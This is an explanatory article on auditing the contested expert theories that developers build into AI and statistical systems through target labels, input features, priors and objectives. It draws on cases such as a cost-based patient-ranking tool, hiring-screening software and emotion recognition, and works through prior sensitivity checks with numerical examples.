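# Auditing the contested expert theories that developers build into AI systems

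## How an expert's theory becomes part of an AI system

An *expert theory* is a claim that specialists hold about how some part of the world works, and that developers rely on when they design an AI system. For example, a team that builds a tool for sorting hospital patients has to decide what makes someone ill enough to need extra help, and it usually takes the answer from doctors or actuaries. An expert theory is *contested* if qualified specialists dispute it, or if they widely accept it but nobody has tested it directly, since a whole profession can agree on something false.

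Developers build an expert's theory into software without stating it, through choices such as using one database column instead of another or adding a penalty to a formula. The people who use the system may never learn that anyone made these choices. Auditors of expert theories look for the choices and check whether the claims behind them hold.

Many of these systems are statistical models that learn from past records. Developers often want to measure or predict a *construct*, something they cannot observe directly, such as health need or job aptitude. Hospitals don't record need directly, so developers pick a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that they use in the construct's place. The recorded quantity that the model learns to predict is its *target variable*, or label, and the inputs it uses are its *features*. A *prior* is a probability distribution that represents what the developers believe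 about a quantity before they see the data. The *objective* is whatever training rewards or penalises. In a simple model, it is a loss function, a formula that assigns a penalty to each error.

### One system and four points of entry

American health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give selected patients dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so software ranks the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used ranking tool, using its inputs, its scores and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The tool automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and prompted doctors to consider it for their patients who scored above the 55th.

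A theory first entered the tool through its target variable. The tool predicted each patient's total medical spending in the coming year, on the theory that spending tracks health need. This choice was reasonable because sicker patients do cost more on average, cutting costs was one of the programme's aims, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. The researchers point to barriers to care and to distrust or bias in the clinic as likely reasons. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then trained new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label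 was total cost and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions.

Ranking patients by need makes sense only under another theory, that the neediest patients gain the most from the programme. Health systems assumed this was true, which let them forecast who would be sick instead of answering the harder causal question of whom the programme would help.

The second way a theory enters a system is through the choice of features. This tool used age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, and left out race. Many developers would add whatever else they had, reasoning that a useless input does no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that this reasoning can fail when the label is a proxy. Their main example uses arrests as a proxy for crime. If two people have identical arrest records but one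 lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record there. This assumes that neighbourhood itself has little to do with offending. A model that includes neighbourhood will correctly forecast more arrests for that person, and developers who treat arrests as crime will wrongly expect more crime. Developers should drop a feature when, with the other features held fixed, it correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. They can compute the correlation with the proxy, but they usually have no record of the true outcome, so they must rely on a theory of how the labels came about. Hiring tools and emotion recognition software depend on similar choices of target and input.

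Theories also enter through the model's structure and its priors. In *Charlson comorbidity health analytics*, Charlson, Wells and Hollenberg (2026) find patients at high risk of hospital admission with an index that is a weighted sum over 38 chronic conditions. In a plain sum, kidney failure adds as many points for a diabetic patient as for anyone else, which is a medical claim that could be false. Data alone often cannot show which structure is right. An essay by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, explains that many different causal models can produce the same data set, so the modeller needs experiments or expert knowledge to decide what causes what. If nobody recorded access to care, for instance, the modeller has to state how ethnicity affects access and how access affects costs.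 A prior expresses this kind of assumption in numbers. A developer who starts out confident that access varies little between patients will interpret low spending as good health.

The last of the four is the objective. Somebody has to decide how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to enrol a fairly healthy one. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) gives the example of the F-beta measure, a standard performance score that combines precision (the share of the model's positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of real positives that it catches). The balance between them depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be, which the formula does not determine. In chatbots, expert-written rubrics can serve as the objective.

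### Why accuracy tests miss a false theory

Developers usually test a model by holding back some of the records, having the model predict their labels, and counting how often it is right. The held-back labels come from the same column as the training labels, so if that column records spending, and spending is a poor guide to need, the test will not reveal the problem.

Some arithmetic makes the size of the problem plain. Suppose that a yes/no label matches a patient's true condition in 70% of cases, and that a model matches the label in 95% of cases, with errors independent of the label's errors. The model is right about the condition when it agrees with a correct label, and also when it disagrees with a wrong one:

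0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.665 + 0.015 = 0.68

So the developer reports 95% accuracy, but the real accuracy is 68%. Better engineering barely helps, because a model that matched the label every time would still be right only 70% of the time. Each extra point of measured accuracy here adds 0.4 of a point of real accuracy. If the label were right less than half the time, each extra point would lower real accuracy.

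Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, the answer can range from 65%, if the model differs from the label only where the label is correct, to 75%, if it differs only where the label is wrong. It also matters whether the label's errors follow a pattern. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that the usual advice to add more information holds when a proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise. The errors in the spending label were systematic and disadvantaged Black patients.

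According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, such errors persist because of a "label-matching" idea of accuracy, which judges a model only by whether its predictions agree with its labels. Detecting the errors requires a second measurement that does not depend on the theory in question. Obermeyer and colleagues could use the patients' diagnoses, blood pressure readings and laboratory results for this.

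Their data also separate three audits that people tend to run together.

| Audit | What the auditor compares | Result for the patient-ranking tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Predictions with labels | High scorers did cost more: roughly $35,000 a year in the top 5%, against about $5,000 at the median score |
| Bias between groups | Predictions with labels, group by group | At the median score, costs were close: $5,147 for Black patients, $4,995 for White patients |
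| Assumptions | The label and other design choices with independent evidence about the construct | At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker |

People usually cite this study as a case of racial bias, and it is one, but a bias audit that also used spending as its measure would have passed the tool. A false theory may also harm every group equally, and then comparing groups won't reveal the harm.

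### Disputes over facts, meanings and values

Specialists who disagree about a theory may be disagreeing about quite different things, and the remedy depends on which.

Whether the patients at highest risk gain most from extra care is a question of fact. Inoue (2025), in *The High-benefit Approach*, argues that they do not always gain the most. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, contrast a comatose patient on a ventilator, who will run up enormous bills that a care coordinator can do little about, with someone who has just started insulin and may need only a few well-timed calls. They compared the two theories among 9,266 patients in Washington State on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by predicted risk of emergency and hospital visits.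 The other switched to ranking them by how much the programme was expected to reduce those visits, and had an estimated 92.4 fewer visits per 1,000 member-months as a result. The effect was similar across racial groups, so a bias audit would probably have missed whatever was wrong with the old ranking. However, the study did not randomise the clinics, and several of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that delivered the care. Both rankings also covered only the 30% of patients at highest risk, so the study did not test whether risk is a sound first filter.

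Randomised trials are better evidence, though they can also leave the theory in doubt. MIT News reported that a trial of a celebrated programme for very heavy users of hospitals in Camden, New Jersey, found no reduction in readmissions. Either the theory was wrong and intensive coordination cannot change such patients' outcomes, or the programme never properly delivered the coordination. Finkelstein, Cantor and colleagues (2024) investigated which explanation was right in *The Camden Coalition Care Management Program Improved Intermediate Care Coordination*. As the title indicates, coordination did improve, which counts against the theory.

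Trials and more data cannot settle a dispute over what a term means. Two doctors can agree on every fact about a patient and still rank the patient's need differently, because one takes "need" to mean how ill someone is and the other takes it to mean how much someone could benefit from care. The developers have to say which meaning they adopted and defend it, or test how much the ranking changes under the other meaning.

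Some of the questions are about values, such as whether a care programme exists to save money or to relieve illness. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) tells developers to describe the ideal target before they work with any data, because that target "embodies our value system". In The Regulatory Review's *The Hidden Governance in AI*, Abigail Jacobs and Deirdre Mulligan argue that the public should have a say when a government agency turns a vague word into a numerical cut-off, or prefers false negatives to false positives. That seems right, because a cardiologist knows better than most people how often each error happens and what follows from it, but has no special authority to decide which error a society should accept.

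One design choice can combine a factual claim, a definition and a value judgment. The developers who used spending as the label for need assumed that costs track illness, that "need" means illness, and that saving money was a proper aim. If an auditor sends all three assumptions to a panel of doctors, the doctors will be answering a question that is only partly medical.

### Construct validity

These problems all concern *construct validity*, the degree to which a measure captures the construct it stands for. The term was the main innovation of an American Psychological Association committee that was working out, in the early 1950s, what researchers should investigate before they publish a psychological test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, set out the reasoning in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

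Psychologists had usually validated a test by correlating it with a criterion, an outcome that everyone accepted as a true measure of the trait. For many traits, no such outcome exists. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" that researchers check against psychiatrists' ratings. When asked about one patient, a psychiatrist admits that the man seemed easygoing, but seeing him straighten a desk blotter decided the rating. The psychiatrists' ratings may be no better than the drawing test as a measure of rigidity. Developers who treat expert ratings as ground truth face the same problem.

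They proposed instead to check the measure against predictions from a nomological network, their term for the laws that connect the construct to things people can observe and to other constructs. Suppose a test is meant to measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores should correlate with how much students' palms sweat after they hear they failed an exam (.50 in their example), with friends' ratings of tenseness (.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (.68). The scores should be almost unrelated to social class or career aims, or the test might be measuring academic ambition. The same method works on the spending label. If spending measured health need, equally sick patients would cost about the same whatever their race, but their costs differ by race.

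The predictions used to validate a measure come from a theory, so the validation convinces only people who accept that theory. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. When a predicted correlation does not appear, either measure or the construct itself may be at fault. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) argues that in economics, too, a measure that does not fit a weak theory may count against the theory. An auditor can therefore use a failed check on a label as evidence about the belief that led someone to choose it, as well as about the label.

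Some computer scientists have pressed for construct validity in AI for years, and since 2025 it has come up regularly in work on AI evaluation. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) separate claims about a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, from claims about a construct. A high score on mathematical olympiad problems is decent evidence that a system can answer textbook algebra questions, but much weaker evidence that it has "human-expert-level mathematical reasoning", a claim that needs support from other kinds of test. The concept now also appears in rules for running and grading studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI help can raise test scores through fluent or wordy answers without improving human skill, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic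 General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades safety studies partly on whether they measured what they claimed to measure.

Researchers disagree about how serious a validity failure is. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that the lack of validation makes many AI benchmarks largely useless. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a test that fails as a measure of reasoning may still support a narrower claim. The patient-ranking tool supports the second view. It forecast spending well, and the harm came from treating its output as a forecast of need.

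### The order of an audit

An audit of expert theories has six steps. The auditor finds the theories in a system, rates how doubtful each one is, and collects specialists' judgments on the doubtful ones in a form that shows where they disagree. The auditor then weights those judgments, tests the system under the rival theories before release, and decides what to do about the questions that remain open.

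## Finding theories in the target and the inputs

The simplest way to reconstruct the theories behind a system is to write down its purpose, what it predicts and which inputs it uses, then ask what would have to be true for that prediction to serve that purpose. Each answer is a candidate theory. The auditor then asks what the developers think each input column shows about a person, and why they think so.

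### Seven questions about a hiring tool

Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, turned this reconstruction into a matrix for auditing software that employers use to find, screen, interview and select applicants. They wanted to check what bias audits miss, such as whether a program that rates trustworthiness from a video interview measures trustworthiness at all. The matrix has seven elements, each with a question and a method for answering it.

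| Element | Question | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | What is the tool? | Read the sales copy |
| Funnel stage | Does it work at sourcing, screening, interviewing or selection? | Match the sales copy to the list of stages |
| Goal | What do people intend to use it for? | Read the sales copy; interview developers and hiring managers |
| Data | What data do developers use to train, test and run it? | Hold the same interviews; inspect the data |
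| Function | How does it work, and what does it optimise? | Hold the same interviews; inspect the models and the product |
| Assumption | Why is it useful, and how do an applicant's data supposedly relate to the manager's goals? | Interview developers and hiring managers |
| Epistemological roots | Where do the assumptions come from, and what have critics said about them? | Search archives; interview developers and managers and observe them at work |

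The stage matters because employers use these tools one after another. A program that ranks CVs can rank only the people whom an earlier program invited to apply, so its results also depend on the theory of who looks promising that developers built into the earlier program.

An auditor should write the assumption as a full sentence with a "because" in it. For a tool that compares applicants' CVs with those of successful employees, Sloane and colleagues suggest roughly this wording: the tool works because the attributes on successful employees' CVs are good predictors of future success. This makes it easier to see the weak point, which is that the company has records only of people it hired and can't learn from them how the rejected applicants would have done.

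"Epistemological roots" is their term for the claims to knowledge that a system depends on and the history of those claims. They used public information to fill in the matrix for four commercial screening tools. Codility, which scores coding exercises, is based on the tradition of vocational aptitude testing. Humantic infers personality from CVs and social media profiles, which works only if personality is stable over time and predicts performance. They traced Pymetrics, which scores applicants on games, to the eugenic idea that ability is innate and that tests reveal it.

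A claim with disreputable origins can still be true. In response to the Pymetrics entry, a vendor could argue that games might predict job performance whether or not the abilities behind them are innate. The history is useful mainly because it helps the auditor find the claim's critics. For example, psychologists increasingly dispute how stable personality is. An outsider can check the claim of stability by submitting the same CV in a different file format, which should not change the person's score.

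The matrix is still a proposal, and its designers call for research on whether it reduces harm. Completing its last two rows takes skills that most audit teams lack, so the designers want psychologists, social scientists and historians of science to join the lawyers and data scientists.

### Working out the ideal target

The matrix does not show how to tell whether a target fits its goal. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) developed a method for doing this with published medical tools. They identify the main clinical goal from an article's introduction, where the developers justify the project, and then the function the tool should perform to meet that goal. From these they work out what the model would have to predict and who or what should supply the labels: specialists or general practitioners, laboratory results, or current or historical records. They then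 compare this ideal target with the one the developers used.

One of their cases was a tool for referring people with lower back pain to treatment. The ideal target was the treatment that would help each patient most, with labels from follow-up results. The developers had no follow-up results, so their model instead predicted the treatment to which clinicians had referred each patient. Substituting this target for the ideal one relies on the expert theory that clinicians already refer patients to the treatment that suits them best.

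The researchers searched articles published between January 2023 and June 2024 for tools that use the free text in health records. They found 72 records and kept 10 articles after screening. In three of the ten, the tool's target did not match its goal. One was the back pain tool. Another was meant to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by a hospital's official criteria, but its training labels came from past decisions that had not always followed those criteria. The third was meant to catch depression that doctors miss in cancer patients, but its labels were recorded diagnoses, so it was trained to classify the patients whom doctors had missed as not depressed.

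All three teams discussed the problem in their articles. They carried on because the data could still serve another goal. Automation might save time even if it did not improve decisions, and a comparison of two data sources could be publishable regardless of what the label meant. But the short summaries obscured the limitation. The back pain abstract still referred to "suggesting optimal treatments for individual patients".

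Kernahan and colleagues acknowledge that ten articles cannot show how common this is. They did not have full access to the data and relied on what the developers disclosed, so they classed the other seven articles as "no target variable construct invalidity observed" rather than as valid. Those seven could include articles whose developers had not noticed their own theory.

### How data scientists choose a target

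For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had picked targets. "Bricolage" means making do with the materials at hand. The interviewees usually started with the data they had, tried a target, looked at the results and tried again, rather than starting with a concept and designing a measure of it. They wanted a valid target, but also one that a model could predict well and that was simple to explain, inexpensive to obtain and usable in other institutions.

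Guerdan and colleagues describe five strategies, and each can bring in a theory:

- **Piggybacking** is reusing a target from an earlier project. One interviewee proposed predicting whether university applicants would earn a grade average above 3.0, because other admissions teams had done so.
- **Composing** is combining several outcomes. One interviewee measured "academic work ethic" as the gap between students' grades and the grades that their test scores predicted. This assumes that the gap reflects effort, and not illness, a job or harder courses.
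- **Swapping** is replacing a target that fails some criterion. A researcher studying complications of diabetes moved from heart disease to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict.
- **Bridging** is using a cheap stand-in and checking it against a better measure where one exists. An online learning company estimated reading ability from pupils' work on an early lesson, then compared the estimates with the few reading test scores it had.
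- **Refining** is adjusting a definition until it fits. One data scientist went through 20 to 30 rounds with a vet to define animal diseases, and accepted that about 10% of the labels would be wrong.

When these aims conflicted, interviewees usually compromised on validity. Several had fixed cut-offs for predictive performance. One would drop a project that scored below 0.7 on a common measure for which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. None of the study's examples includes a similar cut-off for validity, which no single number can measure. The researchers use the term "standard erosion" for gradually lowering a requirement over successive attempts.

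An auditor should ask which targets the team tried and abandoned, and why. If the team dropped a target because the model predicted it badly, it chose the final target at least partly for convenience, even if the documentation gives another reason.

The two studies suggest different remedies. Kernahan and colleagues want the goal to determine what data developers collect. Guerdan and colleagues think strict top-down planning would fail in projects that cannot afford new data, and would prefer teams to set a minimum standard for each criterion before they start. Their fifteen interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks and described their own past work, so the study is better evidence that these habits exist than of how widespread they are. An auditor can combine the two ideas by writing down the ideal target at the start, letting the team improvise, and measuring how far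 the team has drifted from that target.

### The spending label and what followed

The tool that ranked patients by predicted spending shows how much can depend on a target that a whole industry takes for granted. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

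The error was hard to see because spending and illness are closely related. In the researchers' experiments, the 3% of patients ranked highest by a model trained to predict costs accounted for 16.5% of all costs and 10.5% of active chronic conditions. When the model was trained to predict chronic conditions instead, the top 3% accounted for 12.1% of costs and 14.8% of conditions. Either model could seem a reasonable way to find patients who need help, but the share of Black patients was nearly twice as high in the group selected by the second.

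Doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions, but they did not correct the error either. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, picking at random would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. A developer who points to human review as the safeguard against a false theory should have to show figures like these.

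The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training method. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. At the time of publication, they planned to build the improvement into a later version. In a statement to Healthcare Finance News, the seller, Optum, thanked the researchers for their work, "including their validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost", which nobody had disputed.

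Finding such an error doesn't always require much data, but someone first has to think of alternative labels to compare. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels, and reported that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available records, was enough to identify the least biased of the three.

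### Theories in the inputs

A theory that developers remove from the target can return through the inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict spending on a synthetic version of the same patient data. One used all 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year and selected more Black patients. Past spending helps predict future spending partly because it reflects how easily a person gets care, not only how ill they are.

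The auditor should ask whether each input, including those the developers left out, bears on the construct or only on the proxy. For example, neither including race nor excluding it is a neutral choice. According to *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024), medical records capture family history of disease less completely for Black patients. A model without race underestimated their risk because it treated a blank family history as if it meant the same thing for everyone. When the researchers added race, Black patients' share of the higher-risk half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. But a race adjustment can also introduce a dubious claim. According to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023), the race term in a formula for kidney function implied that Black people have healthier kidneys than otherwise similar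 White people.

Information that no column records is harder to notice. Elstner and Potthast (2026), in *Representation Fidelity*, propose asking people to describe themselves for the purpose of the decision and comparing their descriptions with the data the system uses. A bank might ask how long applicants have held their current job, on the theory that a long stay signals reliability. An applicant who had just moved to a better job would explain that in a letter, but the form has no place for it. Discrepancies where the person supplies something the record lacks are among the most informative.

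The idea is sensible, but there is little evidence for it so far. Language models wrote the 30,000 letters in the collection to match 1,000 loan applicants in a German data set from the 1970s. Nobody yet knows what real borrowers would add. There is also no principled threshold for how much mismatch is too much.

### Emotions read from faces

Emotion recognition software takes an image or video of a face and outputs a label such as "angry" or "happy". Developers often base both the input and the target on the theory that a face shows what a person feels. They get many of their training labels from people who look at faces and name the emotion. If the theory is false, the annotators and the model will make the same mistake.

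The assumption comes largely from basic emotion theory, which holds that humans evolved a small set of emotions, each with its own recognisable facial expression. Its best-known evidence is a 1971 study by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen among the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, who had little contact with outsiders. Ekman and Friesen told participants short stories and asked them to pick the photographed face that matched each one. Participants mostly picked the expected face, although they did not reliably tell fear from surprise.

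In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on facial expressions and emotion. They argued that anger can be inferred from a scowl only if angry people usually scowl (reliability), people seldom scowl for other reasons (specificity), and both hold across cultures and situations (generalisability). They found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but angry people often do something else, and people also scowl when concentrating or confused. They also criticised experiments like the one with the Fore, because people appear to agree more when they choose from a short list of options than when they answer in their own words.

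Some defenders of the theory cite a survey that Ekman published in 2016, in which about 80% of the emotion researchers who responded saw compelling evidence for universal signals in the face or voice. The result shows that the theory is contested rather than discredited, but it is not evidence about faces. Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner made a more substantial argument in *Mapping the Passions* (2019), published in the same journal issue as the review. They argued that the debate had focused on six stereotyped faces, whereas people distinguish dozens of emotions from the face, body and voice together.

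Newer studies give each side some support. In 2021 Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries, and found that sixteen facial expressions tended to occur in similar contexts around the world. That is good evidence of regularity across cultures. But the network had learned from human ratings of expressions, and the videos contain no record of what anyone felt. Also in 2021, Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols pooled studies that did measure people's emotions. The correlation between the strength of the emotion people reported and the strength of the predicted expression averaged about 0.30, so one accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in the other.

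A hiring tool needs much more than an average tendency, because it has to infer one applicant's feelings from their face. Neither line of research supports that inference. The tool then has to predict job performance from those feelings, and Sloane and colleagues say vendors have not supported that step either. Microsoft withdrew emotion inference from its face analysis service in 2022, citing the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are.

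The European Union went further with its AI Act, which since 2 February 2025 has prohibited selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the law, cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems. It lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which are failures on the same three tests as in the 2019 review. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, which would remain even if the science improved.

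The ban is narrower than its reasoning might suggest. It applies only to inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, so it doesn't cover software that judges mood from written text. Under the Act, detecting a smile counts as emotion recognition only if the system also infers that the person is happy. Outside work and education, the Act generally regulates emotion recognition as high-risk. The scientific doubts apply just as much to the medical and safety uses that the Act exempts from the ban, so developers still have to show that the theory holds there.

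### The assumption register

An auditor records the findings in an *assumption register*, a table listing each expert theory in a system, where it enters, its evidence, rival theories and what depends on it. Here are two rows, one for the patient-ranking tool and one for a hypothetical video interview tool.

| Expert theory | Where it enters | Evidence | Rivals | What depends on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
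| A patient's spending next year tracks the patient's need for care | Target variable | For: sicker patients cost more on average. Against: with equal numbers of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year | Chronic conditions track need better; so do avoidable emergency and hospital costs | Every risk score, and automatic selection above the 97th percentile |
| An applicant's facial movements show what the applicant feels | Input features, and the annotators' labels | For: some expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide. Against: reported feelings and predicted expressions correlate at only about 0.30 | Expressions vary with situation, culture and person; faces signal what people want from others | The emotion scores, any ranking that uses them, and whether an EU employer may use the tool |

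Each entry in the first column has to be a sentence that could turn out to be false. "Facial analysis" is a topic, and nobody can look for evidence against a topic. Each row should also hold only one claim. For example, "spending tracks need" and "the neediest patients benefit most" are separate theories, and evidence against one may not count against the other. Targets that the team tried and dropped belong under rivals, since someone once thought them plausible.

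### How the search fails

Developers and managers may recite the sales copy. The matrix makes this easy because several of its rows begin with marketing material. Signs of this are an answer to "why does this work?" that restates the goal, such as "it works because it identifies the best candidates", or a phrase that several people use when none of them can describe a result that would count against it. Asking about single cases helps, because such questions are difficult to answer with a slogan. One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on automated essay scoring, printed out students' essays, handed them to former teachers and asked why someone had given each one its label.

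Sometimes a team quietly redefines the goal to fit the data. The auditor can find this in the documents, for example when the team proposed better diagnosis but reported time saved in its evaluation. Changing a goal can be reasonable, since designers often learn that they misunderstood the original problem. But in the three medical articles, nobody had questioned the original problem, and it remained unsolved. The auditor should compare dated versions of the goal and look for the reason for each change. A reason about patients is a good sign. If the only reason is that the data were available, the auditor should add a row to the register for whatever connects the new goal to the old one.

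The hardest theory to find is one so familiar that nobody thinks of it as a theory. Interviews do not help much, because people cannot report an assumption they have not noticed. A sign of such a theory is an evidence column that is empty or contains only precedent, such as "everyone predicts cost" or "everyone uses this measure". The essay-scoring developer had adopted the most prominent measure in the research literature, and found that a model tuned to it almost never gave the top mark. The problem was obvious in use, with some students submitting 30 to 60 versions of an essay to try to get a perfect score.

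Someone with different training may also notice such a problem. Another interviewee was building a model to flag coeliac disease among all the patients of a general clinic, and the model predicted test results well. The interviewee, who was interested in biostatistics, realised that doctors had ordered the test only for people who already looked ill. The team could not solve the problem and abandoned the project.

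## Finding theories in priors and model structure

An auditor can ask about a target or an input by its column name. A theory can also be built into a model's mathematics, where it has no such label and appears as a pair of numbers in a settings file, a missing arrow in a diagram or a straight line in place of a curve. To find it, the auditor restates each of these as a claim about the world that could be false.

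### Turning mathematics back into claims

A prior is the easiest to translate into a claim experts can assess. Suppose the code contains Beta(7.6, 14.1), a distribution over proportions between 0 and 1. In *bayprior*, a paper on software for documenting priors in clinical trials, Penn (2026) derives these numbers from a specialist's opinion that about 35% of patients will respond to a drug, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An auditor can work backwards from the numbers. The middle 95% of the distribution runs from 0.17 to 0.56, so the auditor can ask other oncologists whether they agree that the response rate has a 95% chance of being between 17% and 56%.

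In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. A missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow, because it fixes the effect at exactly zero, while an arrow allows an effect of any size. If illness and access to care both have arrows to spending, but access has no arrow to illness, the diagram's designers have claimed that poor access never makes anyone sicker. Records can test some of these claims, but only an experiment can test the others. For example, if access affects spending only through the number of visits, and nothing else links the three, then records should show that access and spending are unrelated among patients with the same number of visits.

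A fixed functional form is a choice of equation. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (Riegler, Hellton and colleagues, 2025) models the strength of concrete as a weighted sum of its ingredients and its age. Concrete hardens quickly in the first days and weeks and then levels off, but in a weighted sum day 300 adds as much strength as day 3. To expose such an assumption, the auditor varies one input across its range while holding the others constant, and asks a specialist whether the predicted line is believable.

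Simulators, programs that generate artificial cases from rules about a process, contain many theories. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes how the makers of two diabetes drugs predicted children's responses with models built on earlier studies and the children's starting measurements. An auditor would list the equations and constants in such a model, ask where each came from, and run the model on past cases with known outcomes.

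### Three checks on a prior

A *prior predictive check* tests whether a prior implies believable data. The analyst draws a value of the unknown quantity from the prior, simulates a data set using that value, and repeats this a few thousand times. A specialist then judges whether the simulated data could occur. Judging data suits specialists better than answering questions about coefficients. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, by Falconer, Frank and colleagues, reports the long-standing argument that experts know the observable quantities in their field well but struggle to form beliefs about a model's parameters.

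*Prior-data conflict* occurs when the real data would be surprising if the prior were right. The analyst can measure it by counting how many simulated data sets are at least as extreme as the real one. Penn's software uses a shortcut that treats both prior and data as normal distributions:

z = (observed value − prior mean) / √(prior variance + variance of the observed value)

A z beyond about 2 in either direction corresponds to a probability below 5%. The software prints four other measures of conflict, but Penn points out that all five depend on the same distance between prior and data, so their agreement adds no evidence.

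*Prior sensitivity analysis* measures how much the conclusions depend on the prior. The analyst changes the prior, recomputes the *posterior* (the distribution that combines prior and data), and records how it changed. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, change the prior by raising it to a power, which strengthens it if the power is above 1 and weakens it if below. They do the same to the likelihood, the part of the calculation that carries the data. This approximates having more or fewer observations. If the posterior responds to both changes, prior and data are probably in conflict. If it responds to changes in the prior but hardly to changes in the likelihood, the data are too weak to determine the conclusion. For instance, if a researcher expects a condition to affect one person in a thousand and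 finds no cases among 100 people, the estimate still depends mostly on the prior.

In one of their examples, the priors encoded a theory that nobody held. They predicted body fat from thirteen measurements and gave every coefficient the same prior, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. This looked reasonable in preliminary prior predictive checks. But wrist circumference varies much less between people than abdominal circumference (a variance of 0.83 against 102.65), so a prior that was vague for the abdominal coefficient was restrictive for the wrist coefficient. The sensitivity analysis flagged only the wrist coefficient, which moved from −1.45 to −1.86 when they rescaled the priors.

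They changed that prior because its strength was accidental, and they warn against adjusting priors just to make the alerts stop. If a specialist chose the prior on purpose, a conflict is evidence about either the specialist's theory or the data. Riegler and colleagues raise the second possibility for their heart disease records, in which 46% of people had the disease, far more than in the general population. A prior based on the general population could be right and still conflict with those records.

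### A believer and a sceptic

Suppose a tool recommends an exercise programme for back pain if the expected success rate is above 0.5. One specialist believes in the programme and holds a prior of Beta(14, 6), which is equivalent to having already seen 14 successes and 6 failures. A sceptic holds Beta(2, 2), equivalent to two of each. To update a Beta prior, the analyst adds the new successes to the first number and the new failures to the second. The expected success rate is the mean of the distribution, which is the first number divided by the sum of both.

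A trial then produces 8 successes in 20 patients. The believer's posterior is Beta(22, 18), with a mean of 22/40 = 0.55, and the sceptic's is Beta(10, 14), with a mean of 10/24 = 0.42. The tool recommends the programme under the believer's prior but not under the sceptic's. If the trial had instead produced 80 successes in 200 patients, the means would have been 0.43 and 0.40, and the tool would have rejected the programme under both priors.

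The last two rows of this table apply Kallioinen and colleagues' method to the believer's prior, with powers of one half and two.

| Prior | Mean after 8 of 20 | Mean after 80 of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believer, Beta(14, 6) | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Sceptic, Beta(2, 2) | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Believer weakened, Beta(7.5, 3.5) | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Believer strengthened, Beta(27, 11) | 0.60 | 0.45 |

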